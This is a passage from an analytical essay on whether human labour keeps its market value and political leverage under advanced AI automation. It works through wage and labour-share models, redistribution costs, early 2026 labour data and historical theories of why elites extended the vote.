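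The obvious reply is that customers need an income. Carers, cooks and singers could hire one another, but they would have to buy food, power and machine-made goods from the people who own the land and the machines. Suppose they spend 40 per cent of their income on one another's services and the rest on those goods. Each $100 that owners or the government pay them would then support about $167 in wages, because some of the money changes hands several times before it returns to the owners. If owners and the government paid them nothing, their wages would soon fall to nothing too, unless they had land to live off.

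So a preference for human service creates jobs only if the rich have it themselves or if somebody gives money to people who do. Goldstein and Salib rely on the second possibility. They argue that the more a government redistributes, the more ordinary people can spend, and the more the economy produces what those people want. But an economy built on human service would then depend on the government's willingness to redistribute, so it could not substitute for political power.

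It might not provide much political power either. A strike by power workers can stop a country within hours, but even a long strike by wedding singers would only disappoint people. If millions of people competed to look after a few rich families, each family could easily replace anyone who asked for more, so people could keep their jobs and still lose most of their leverage. Care work would probably spread income more widely than performing, because one nurse can sit with only a few patients, while a famous singer can fill a stadium and leave thousands of other singers without an audience.

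### Income from shares and pensions

Those who think people could be secure without being needed point first to income from owning capital. Suppose owners now receive $40 of every $100 an economy produces. If full automation raised that $100 to $1,000 and all of it went to owners, their income would rise 25-fold. A retirement fund that now yields $2,000 a year would yield $50,000, provided it kept its share of the economy's capital. Many workers with modest savings could stop working and live better than before.

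A fund might not keep its share of total wealth, because much of the new wealth could come from businesses that ordinary investors can't buy into, as Beren Millidge warns in his comparison with English landowners. Many people also have no fund. About 60 per cent of American adults own shares, directly or through a retirement account, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine tenths of the total value, and the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. In poorer countries, far fewer people own shares.

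Pensions also differ in what they depend on. A retirement account invested in shares would benefit from higher profits. A pension that promises a fixed sum would not grow with the economy, though its owner could buy more if prices fell. Most state pensions rely heavily on taxes on current workers' wages, so the people who receive them still depend on the labour market after they retire. If those wages disappeared, the government would have to tax profits, land or something else to keep paying.

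### Votes and rights

People without capital would need the government to support them, and Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) gives the most detailed argument that voters could make it do so. They ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space, and conclude that most would and that several would become stronger. They think the writers who predict disaster are repeating Karl Marx's mistake. Marx was right that wages were under pressure and wealth was concentrating, but he did not foresee how democratic governments would respond, for example by building welfare states.

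They defend markets partly because people often can't explain what they want until they see what is on offer and at what price, so even a brilliant AI planner would lack information that markets bring out. They also expect AI to make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts, which would help markets work. They doubt that goods will become so plentiful that prices stop mattering, because the population may grow along with production.

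Part of their case for democracy comes from selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power. Suppose a dictator needs the support of 1,000 officers and has $1 billion to spend on keeping it. He can give each officer $1 million. An elected leader with the same budget who needs 20 million votes could give each supporter only $50, so she will usually win more support by building roads and schools that everyone can use. The calculation depends on how many supporters she needs, whether or not they have jobs, so votes might protect people after their work has lost its value.

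Goldstein and Salib also draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites extended the vote. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise them higher benefits, but the poor know that the promise may lapse once the danger passes. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because the rich can't take it back without broad consent or a coup. On this account, an unemployed majority could keep demanding support long after it had stopped being dangerous.

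They accept that AI could help governments detect a planned revolt, but think new technology might also make powerful weapons available to ordinary citizens, which would give leaders more to fear. This safeguard is hardly reassuring, since citizens with such weapons could also kill their neighbours.

Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with oil states that Kulveit and his co-authors use. In the classic account by the economist Hazem Beblawi, a rentier state lives on money from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. By contrast, the government of an AI economy would have to tax companies and citizens who owned AI systems. If the owners shut the systems down, the government would lose revenue, as it does now when workers strike. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect the government to keep depending on its citizens.

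But in this argument only owners have leverage, because people who own nothing would have no machines to shut down. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership more widely. They add that if one private company owned all the AI, voters could easily take it over or regulate it heavily, and most of them would gain by doing so. Both replies depend on voters already getting their way. The second also depends on the police and the army enforcing the decision against a company whose software they might rely on. Goldstein and Salib name a coup as one of the two ways to take the vote away, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to make coups easier. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect an existing democracy to respond to mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to expect that democracy to last.

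Goldstein and Salib propose changes to today's institutions. If each AI system had a vote, someone with enough computing power could win every election by making millions of copies of a system that shared their opinions. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to systems that simply serve a particular person, or limiting the share of all votes that AI systems can cast. They would write such rules into constitutions so that an ordinary majority could not remove them.

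### What generosity would cost

People who expect to be secure without work also argue that supporting everyone will become very cheap. *Robotize this* (Kapanadze, 2026), an article that predicts AI will make society richer, puts world output at more than $18,000 per person a year, adjusted for price differences between countries. For eight billion people, that is about $144 trillion.

If a basic basket of food, simple housing, heating, clothes, schooling and medical care cost $5,400 a year per person, or about $15 a day, supplying it to everyone would cost $43.2 trillion, or 30 per cent of world output today. If output grew tenfold while the population and the price of the basket stayed the same, the cost would fall to 3 per cent of output. After hundredfold growth, it would be 0.3 per cent. The $5,400 figure is only an illustration, and if the basket cost twice as much, each of these percentages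 would double.

The result changes if land and energy become more expensive. Suppose that half of today's basket, or $2,700, pays for things that depend mainly on land and energy, such as food, housing and heating. The share of world output needed to supply everyone is then:

share = (2,700 × p + 2,700) / (18,000 × g)

Here g is the factor by which output has grown, and p is the factor by which the price of the land-and-energy half has risen relative to goods in general. The other half stays at its present price, which is a cautious assumption because machines would probably make clothes and medical advice cheaper.

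| Price of the land-and-energy half | Today | Output × 10 | Output × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Ten times higher after growth | 30% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| Rises as fast as output | 30% | 16.5% | 15.2% |

Supporting everyone still becomes cheap eventually if the price of land and energy rises more slowly than output. If the price rises as fast as output, the cost never falls below 15 per cent, comparable to a large welfare budget today, however rich the world becomes. Goldstein and Salib see the same danger for wages. They expect highly paid human work to survive only if AI does not compete for the scarce inputs that people need to live.

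The basket can also become only so expensive for the world as a whole. If everyone's food, housing and heating used a fifth of the world's land and energy, and the owners of all land and energy collected half of the world's income, the land and energy in the basket would cost a tenth of that income. But a family whose income grew more slowly than the economy could still become unable to afford the basket, so a right to a fixed share of what the world produces would protect people better than a fixed sum of money.

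A low cost would also mean that most owners didn't have to be generous. If supporting everyone took 0.3 per cent of output, people who received 1 per cent of the world's income could pay for it by giving away 30 per cent of that income, as long as the other owners let them. This is a strong answer to the fear that people will starve because the rich are mostly selfish, but it doesn't help if those in power want people gone or refuse to let anyone else use the land.

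Foreign aid shows that people don't always do good things even when they are cheap. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income in aid, less than half of the 0.7 per cent target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. Several have since made deep cuts. Aid goes to foreigners, who can't vote in the countries that pay for it, so a government would probably treat its own citizens better. But most people in the world are foreigners to the countries that lead in AI, and the calculation for eight billion people depends on somebody paying for them too.

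### Two objections to the "permanent underclass"

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the idea of a permanent underclass rests on the assumption that only capital matters. A person's position also depends on votes, laws, family, reputation and whatever is scarce at the time. Full automation would also affect some kinds of capital differently from others. It would probably raise the value of a power station that supplies a data centre, but it could make an office block built for 2,000 clerks almost worthless. Two people with equal savings today could end up with very different wealth, depending on which assets they hold.

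But money may be able to buy more of those other things than it can now, if machine lawyers, campaigners and guards are as easy to hire as Drago and Laine expect. Krier's objection is therefore less convincing in a country whose courts and elections can be bought, because capital might matter almost as much there as the popular phrase implies.

Other critics reject the phrase but accept that many people may become poor and powerless. Like Borretti, they doubt that today's rich could keep their advantage for long.

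The Roman Empire offers a precedent. Wealthy landowners with large slave estates could produce more cheaply than small farmers, many of whom fell into debt or sold their land and rented it back. Around the year 300, the emperor Diocletian tried to stabilise the economy by making many occupations hereditary, and under Constantine the law tied many tenants to the land. The senatorial elite now had a dependent workforce, but it no longer commanded the soldiers who protected it. By the eighth century it had disappeared as a ruling class in most of the former western empire, and Germanic military families and the Church held power.

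Money could even be dangerous during such a change. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the Roman general Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state would take, which made rich men tempting targets. A small group that gained control of the most powerful AI might similarly want to shut down rival projects and seize the wealth of anyone who could challenge it. On this view, getting rich by helping to build dangerous AI does not make a person safe, and may make everyone less safe, including that person.

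The precedent is a weak guide to timing, because the senators' decline took centuries. If events moved at a similar pace today, a fortune made now could easily last its owner's lifetime. Some senatorial families also adapted, especially in Gaul, where their sons became bishops and royal officials. The senators' fall did not free the people beneath them, since many of their tenants' descendants were still tied to the land under new lords.

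## Whether human work would lose its market value

Some economists think people would still earn wages even if machines were better at every task and customers did not care who did the work. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade by specializing in what it gives up least to make. Ricardo used it to explain why countries trade. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a popular version of the argument in which people are to a very advanced AI as ants are to people. Even that AI would have limited capacity, so it might be worth leaving some work to people.

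### Comparative advantage when AI is scarce and when it is cheap

Suppose an AI system and a person can both write reports and carry out repairs.

| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 20 | 5 reports |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 report |

The AI is better than the person at both writing reports and making repairs. But in the time it takes to make one repair, it could write five reports, while a repair takes her an hour, in which she could write only one. If the AI's owner gives her three reports in exchange for a repair, the owner gains two reports, and she gets three instead of the one she could have written.

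This trade is valuable while AI hours are scarce. If reports sell for $4 each, an hour of the AI's time is worth $400. A repair by the AI costs its owner $20, so the owner would pay a person up to $20 for an hour's work.

Now suppose that anyone can rent another AI hour for $1. A customer with a broken boiler can rent three more minutes for 5 cents to fix it, without taking the AI away from its reports. A person who does one repair an hour can then earn at most 5 cents an hour. They may earn even less, because hiring a person also means finding them, checking their work and insuring against their mistakes.

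The AI's and the person's abilities are the same in both cases, and the AI still gives up five reports for each repair it does. The result depends on the assumption about how cheaply owners can add AI hours. Comparative advantage shows which job the person should do, but it does not guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. Leontief's horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some kind of haulage, but that work no longer earned enough to cover their feed.

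A wage of 5 cents an hour would be less alarming if other prices fell as far. By then a report would cost one cent, so the person could still buy five with an hour's pay. If machines could supply bread and housing at similar prices, she might live quite well, but both need land, which could stay expensive. How well she lives therefore depends on how fast the price of AI falls compared with the price of what she has to buy.

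### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that holds back everything else when there isn't enough of it. Even if software can draw up house plans for free, a builder can't finish more houses without more roofers. Automating the plans therefore raises roofers' wages, because builders compete to hire them.

Bottlenecks like this help explain the two centuries of rising wages that Leontief described. Pessimists claim that wages stop rising when too few tasks are left that only people can do, and economists have recently built models to see when that would happen.

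### Why wages could rise first and then fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground needs a lot, though people find it easy. As computers improve, machines can do more of the tasks.

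Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, in reply to the common claim that new technology creates new jobs. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, means deciding what you want, putting it into words, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. A machine that could do every small task could therefore also do any job people later invented.

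As long as people are scarce compared with machines, output in the model is:

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, A is general productivity, K is capital, L is human labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. σ describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task can become a bottleneck. With σ at 0.5, the value in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the formula becomes much simpler:

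Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

The wage is again the output that one more worker adds:

w = (Y²/A) × ((1 − Φ)/L)²

Suppose that A and L are 1 and K is 4, so that the economy has machines equal to four workers for every person. As machines become able to do more tasks, the formulas give these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
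| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some of the work and people can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. They fall later because the same number of people share fewer of those tasks. In this example, wages reach their lowest point when a fifth of all tasks still need a person. By then there are more people than the remaining human tasks require, so some people do the same tasks as machines, and another worker is worth no more than another machine.

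The fall in wages can be much steeper. In an example by Korinek and Suh with ten machines for every worker and stronger bottlenecks, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. Someone who looked only at wages in such an economy could miss the coming collapse, because wages are highest just before it.

### The race between automation and investment

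The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but in reality owners would build more. More machines make people scarcer by comparison and push wages back up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a less technical account of the same model, describes a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. If automation goes too fast, wages can fall even if machines never learn every task.

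Korinek and Suh work out what happens to wages when some human tasks always remain. With the numbers they use in their simulations, there are three possible outcomes. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, wages eventually grow as fast as output. If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse and stay down.

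Suppose the share of human tasks shrinks by 15 per cent a year. In the long run, output grows by 18 per cent a year and wages by 6 per cent. People become richer every year, but the labour share tends to zero. (The proposition as printed has the labour share tending to one in this case. This looks like a slip, because wages that grow more slowly than output must take up a shrinking part of it.)

Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths. On the "business as usual" path, people always have enough tasks, and output and wages both grow at about 2 per cent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3 years. On the fourth path, AI quickly takes over much of the work but still cannot do some tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once owners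 have built enough machines for people to be scarce again.

Once machines can do every task, no amount of saving or investment keeps wages from collapsing. Society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Like the case for human service and human supervisors, this depends on law and taste. Slower automation would also help workers in the model, but it would reduce output.

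The 5 and 20 years in these simulations come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so they aren't forecasts. The basic model treats all workers as alike. In a version where workers' skills differ, a shrinking group of star workers earns more and more while most people's work loses much of its value, so average wages could hide the fall for a time.

Limited supplies of land, minerals and energy make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add an input to their model that nobody can make more of, and assume that its owners receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even on the business-as-usual path. Machines can never do every task on this path, but the fixed input limits how many machines are worth building, so investment eventually fails to keep up with automation.

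### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing without limit. People may still do some jobs that AI could do. For example, if a good artificial therapist needed a whole data centre, it would make sense to leave therapy to people and use the data centre for something else.

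Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more and more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. His suggested examples are producing energy, feeding and housing people, delivering goods and defending the country. Other work is "supplementary", meaning growth can continue without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. He expects AI to take over all the bottleneck work eventually, but some supplementary work may stay with people for good.

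Human work could lose its market value even if people have a comparative advantage in some jobs. Suppose an AI is relatively better at reports than at repairs, so it specialises in reports and leaves repairs to people. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing power grows, so the economy would end up with many more reports but hardly more repairs. It would then be profitable to use some of the AI for repairs too. Once the AI does both jobs, its costs set the price of both.

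After AI has taken over the bottlenecks, output in the simplest version of the model is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the total amount of computing power, H is the amount of computing power it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output that one unit of computing produces. People and computers used to multiply each other's output, but now they merely add to it. The wage for a particular skill is:

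W = A × (computing power needed to replace one worker with that skill)

If replacing an electrician for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, she earns $30 an hour. If computing power grows a thousandfold, the economy becomes far richer, but she still earns $30 an hour. People whose work AI doesn't take over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would save money by replacing them.

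The electrician's wage stays above 5 cents in this model because one more unit of computing always adds the same amount of output, however much computing there already is. The value of an hour of AI work, measured in goods, therefore never becomes very low. If the supply of land or energy were fixed, each new data centre might add less output than the last, and her wage would then fall. Restrepo thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, so he expects the damage to be limited.

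The labour share is at most H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power of people and Q is that of machines, so it tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By those estimates, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so people still supply nearly all the computing power. But if machine capacity reached 10^30 and each of eight billion people counted for 10^17, the labour share would be at most 0.08 per cent. The comparison with brains is crude, since software already does some office tasks with far less computing power than a brain uses.

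### Whether workers would be worse off

According to Restrepo, total wages could not be lower after such AI arrived than before. Suppose one worker in a hundred, drawn from every trade, moved to an island without AI and worked as people did before it. They would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, their leaving would raise total output, and in a competitive market they would already have left. So their wages must be at least as high as before.

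The argument depends on the island's inhabitants having enough land, fuel and materials, for which they would have to compete with owners of data centres. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if these are scarce, but adds that wages and returns to land together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors". People do own the land as a group, but a tenant with no savings would lose part of her wage without receiving any of the rent.

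In the proof, "before" also means an economy in which computers do no work, whereas today's wages already include the benefit of machines that leave the hardest tasks to people. In the table of wages above, full automation leaves workers exactly as well off as before any machine existed, but more than 60 per cent worse off than at the peak. Restrepo's model has a similar drop when AI becomes able to do the last task that a skill was good for, because people with that skill lose the extra pay they earned for being the only ones who could do it.

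How sudden the change would be depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, wages change smoothly as firms gradually find it worthwhile to automate, and total wages keep rising. If firms have plenty of computing power but need better software, a breakthrough can eliminate a job almost immediately. Some workers would then earn large temporary premiums while others lost much of their income.

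Restrepo's title refers to a loss that doesn't show up in wages. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model output would barely fall. The electrician could therefore keep her $30 an hour and still lose nearly all the leverage that came from being needed.

### Automation that no longer needs workers' savings

Workers also help to pay for new machines, because banks and pension funds invest their savings. If automation cut wages too quickly, workers might save too little to fund more of it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft dated 6 October, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study when automation could continue without those savings.

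In their model, "artificial labour" does the work of people, but investors can own it and build more of it. Output is:

Y = K^α × [(1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and Λ is artificial labour. β is the share of tasks that artificial labour does, and a^θ describes how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do. α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, and ρ sets how easily artificial labour can replace people. The condition for what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway is:

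savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ cost of continued automation

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers, 30 to owners of ordinary capital and 10 to owners of artificial labour. Owners save 30 per cent of their income and workers save 10 per cent. Continued automation costs 15 a year, but owners save only 12, so the other 3 must come from the 6 that workers save. A few years later the economy produces 120, with 54 going to workers, 36 to owners of ordinary capital and 30 to owners of artificial labour. Owners now save almost 20, which is enough to pay for continued automation without workers' savings if it costs 18.

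Workers still receive 45 per cent of all income at that point, so breakaway can come long before people stop working. Wages could also fall while automation still depends on workers' savings. A new step in automation can bring breakaway closer even if it reduces total output, provided it moves enough income from workers to owners, who save a larger share of it in this model.

Building more artificial labour doesn't always hurt workers in the model. It raises their total income if it is a poor enough substitute for them, and lowers it if it is a close one. When ordinary capital receives a third of all income, the dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 3. (Roughly, this means that a 1 per cent change in the relative cost of human and artificial labour leads firms to change the proportions they use by 3 per cent.)

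Near full automation, total labour income is roughly proportional to:

(1 − β) × a^θ × h

If the share of tasks left to people halves every five years, the income from each remaining task has to double every five years to keep their total income steady. Edhan and Hellman don't estimate whether AI would help people that much. They also have no data on how close any economy is to breakaway, so their paper clarifies what to look for but doesn't predict when breakaway would happen.

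A job could outlast most of the tasks in it. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and disappears only when AI can do all of them. If AI can do 90 per cent of all tasks, spread at random, the chance that it can do all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so about 65 per cent of such jobs would still need a person. If AI can do 99 per cent of tasks, fewer than 10 per cent of these jobs would. Employment might therefore stay fairly high until AI can do nearly all tasks, and then fall fast.

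This probably overstates how long jobs would survive. If ten clerks each had one task left that needed a person, their employer could give all ten tasks to one clerk and dismiss the others.

### A falling labour share and falling wages

These models distinguish between the labour share of income, pay and employment, which people often confuse. Suppose an economy of $10 million has 100 workers who earn $60,000 each, so the labour share is 60 per cent. The economy then grows to $100 million. If all 100 workers now earn $80,000, the labour share has fallen to 8 per cent, but every worker is better off than before. If instead ten workers earn $200,000 each and the other 90 earn nothing, average pay among people with jobs has more than tripled, but most of the population has lost its livelihood.

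A falling labour share means that owners are receiving a larger share of income. That may matter a great deal for who has influence, but it doesn't show that anybody's work has lost its value. Average pay is also an unreliable guide, since it can rise even when work hasn't kept its value. A better measure is total pay per adult after inflation, counting adults who have stopped looking for work.

### The evidence up to mid-2026

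The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare people of different ages in occupations where AI could do more or less of the work.

One group of researchers finds no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among the young has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

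The 19 per cent figure compares employment growth in more and less exposed occupations, and isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, for example, a 19 per cent gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones fell from 100 to 89. Some of the missing workers may have found jobs in another occupation, and others may never have been hired.

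The timing allows for explanations other than AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, and few firms could have reorganised their work around it within weeks. Hiring may also have slowed because central banks were raising interest rates sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

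According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the pattern remains when researchers account for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out the technology industry. This makes it less likely that those factors fully explain the pattern. But employers who expect AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring juniors before it can, and the payroll data would look much the same.

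Even if AI is the cause, the finding could mean two things. AI may be replacing the routine work that beginners do and making experienced people more useful, in which case the content of these careers is changing. Or this may be the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement, in which senior staff are replaced later. Experienced workers show no gap so far, which favours the milder interpretation, but pyramid replacement would look the same in its early years.

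Broader statistics provide little evidence about AI's effects so far. American unemployment rose from about 3.6 per cent when ChatGPT appeared to 4.4 per cent in December 2025. That rate is still low by historical standards, and the rise could have many causes. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The share of American income that goes to workers fell by several percentage points after 2000, but most of the fall came before 2012, when generative AI did not yet exist. Economists blame foreign competition, weaker unions, more powerful companies and changes in measurement. They would therefore need to study any further fall carefully before attributing it to AI.

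If generative AI still accounted for only a few per cent of working hours, as Narayanan's figures suggested, a small effect on total employment would not show what happens when firms rely on it heavily. Stable overall employment is therefore little reassurance, though the gap among young workers doesn't prove the pessimists right either.

### The economists' letter of July 2026

Many economists took the possibility of large changes seriously enough to sign a public statement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. They published it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later it had almost 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

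The letter warns that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years". It could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories mention large-scale job losses as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

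The statement is worded conditionally throughout and does not claim that human work will lose its value. Axios attributes the broad agreement to how short and vague the statement is. The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Some have ties to the AI industry, including Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic.

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and thought early regulation was killing technology in Europe. Daron Acemoglu, a signatory and Nobel laureate, replied that AI companies' pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so AI needs redirecting. In Korinek and Suh's terms, Acemoglu wants technology that leaves people with bottleneck tasks to do. Cochrane objects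 partly because he doubts that governments could recognise such technology in advance.

Economists were also divided about jobs. A month before the letter, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect employment, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers show that economists can sign a warning about AI and still have very different expectations about jobs.

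### What would show that work was losing its value

People lose jobs to new technology all the time, and a recession can depress hiring for years. The models suggest some observations that would tell a changing labour market apart from one where human work was becoming worthless.

| What to observe | Work is changing | Work is losing its value |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose exposed jobs | Most find work at similar pay within a few years | Most end up with much lower pay or no work |
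| Pay in jobs that AI can't do | It rises, because these jobs are now the bottlenecks | It falls, because displaced workers compete for them |
| Workers who were 22 to 25 in 2026 | They catch up by their early thirties | They stay behind, and older workers develop a gap too |
| Pay and the price of AI | Pay in a job can rise as AI gets cheaper | Pay in a job falls whenever the AI that can do it gets cheaper |
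| Total pay per adult, after inflation | It grows, perhaps more slowly than output | It falls for years while output grows |

Pay in jobs that AI can't do may be the most useful early sign of whether human work is losing its market value. If electricians and nurses earn more as office work disappears, human labor is still scarce and displaced workers have other jobs to move into, although retraining may be slow and painful. If their pay also falls while the economy is growing, the tasks left for humans are no longer enough to keep everyone's work valuable.

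A long fall in total pay per adult would be the hardest evidence to explain away, because neither a few very high salaries nor a low official unemployment rate could hide it. But this evidence would come late. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are near their peak shortly before they collapse, so good figures in one year would not rule out a sharp fall soon afterwards.

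## Whether political power depends on being needed

Even if most people's work became worthless, they could live well as long as governments still had to listen to them. Drago and Laine think governments would have little reason to, while Goldstein and Salib expect voters to keep their power over the state. Both sides appeal to history, where it is easy to confuse being needed with being dangerous. Striking dockers have power because the port can't run without them, but unemployed people who storm a palace may have power too, although nobody needs them. Full automation would take away the dockers' power almost by definition, but it would weaken the crowd only if machines also made crowds easier to control.

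### Why elites share power

Goldstein and Salib rely on the best-known theory of why rulers give up power, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In this theory, nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution and could not credibly promise future benefits any other way.

The theory makes the surprising prediction that the poor are more likely to win the vote when they can rarely revolt than when they often can. Suppose a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, and the rich pay the poor 20 in that year and nothing in the others. The poor then receive an average of 2 a year. If they had the vote, they could tax the rich and collect 20 every year, so they may refuse to settle for less. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the payments average 18 a year, which may be enough to prevent one without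 changing who rules. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

People are therefore most likely to win lasting power when they are dangerous now but may not be for long. Workers who expect machines to replace them could soon be in that position. On this theory, they should press for legal rights while they can, because cash payments might stop once they were harmless. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away again. They acknowledge that coups happen, and argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and have formed parties. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize, describes how the same difficulty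 in making believable promises can keep harmful institutions in place.

British history fits the theory well. Riots and machine-breaking preceded the reform of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform gave Britain 813,000 voters and left 23 million people without a vote. Parliament saw no need to go further until an economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866. It then raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927, though the wider vote doesn't explain all of that increase, because Britain also had to pay for a world war.

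Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because rival politicians wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in votes for women. British suffragettes smashed windows and set fire to buildings, but few governments can have expected women to overthrow them. A group can evidently gain political power without posing a revolutionary threat.

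### A ruler's choice in numbers

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, extend the theory to include repression. Rulers who face a demand can extend the vote, use force or run the risk of a revolt. In a simplified version, they choose whichever costs them least, and the cost of ignoring the demand is:

cost of ignoring = chance of revolt × loss if it happens

Suppose that rulers would lose 20 by making concessions, 30 by using repression and 100 in a revolt. If they do nothing, there is a 50 per cent chance of a revolt. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show what happens when some of the numbers change.

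| Situation | Concede | Repress | Ignore | What rulers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30 | 50 | Concede |
| Automated forces make repression cheap | 20 | 5 | 50 | Repress |
| The chance of revolt falls to 5 per cent | 20 | 30 | 5 | Ignore the demand |
| Both changes happen, but growth makes concessions very cheap | 1 | 5 | 5 | Concede |

The starting point is the situation Acemoglu and Robinson describe, in which people win concessions because they can do harm. Cheap repression supports the fear that rulers will turn on people they do not need, and fits Duvenaud's prediction of a crackdown on protest. If revolt becomes unlikely, the result is the neglect that Drago and Laine expect. The last row supports the view that people can be secure without being needed, because generosity has become the cheapest way to keep the peace. No row covers a loss of control to AI systems,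 since the calculation assumes that human rulers still decide.

The result in the last row is fragile. If automation cut the cost of repression to 0.5, repression would again cost less than a concession. But growth gives rulers more to lose. If a revolt would cost them 1,000 instead of 100, a 5 per cent chance of one would have an expected cost of 50, and rulers in the third row would concede. A concession worth 1 might also consist of food and rent, with no say in government.

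When rulers need people's work, a revolt does them more damage because workers can stop the factories. Repression is also harder, because imprisoned workers produce nothing and soldiers may refuse to fire. Full automation would remove these problems for rulers, but an angry population could still cut power lines or set fire to a data centre.

### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

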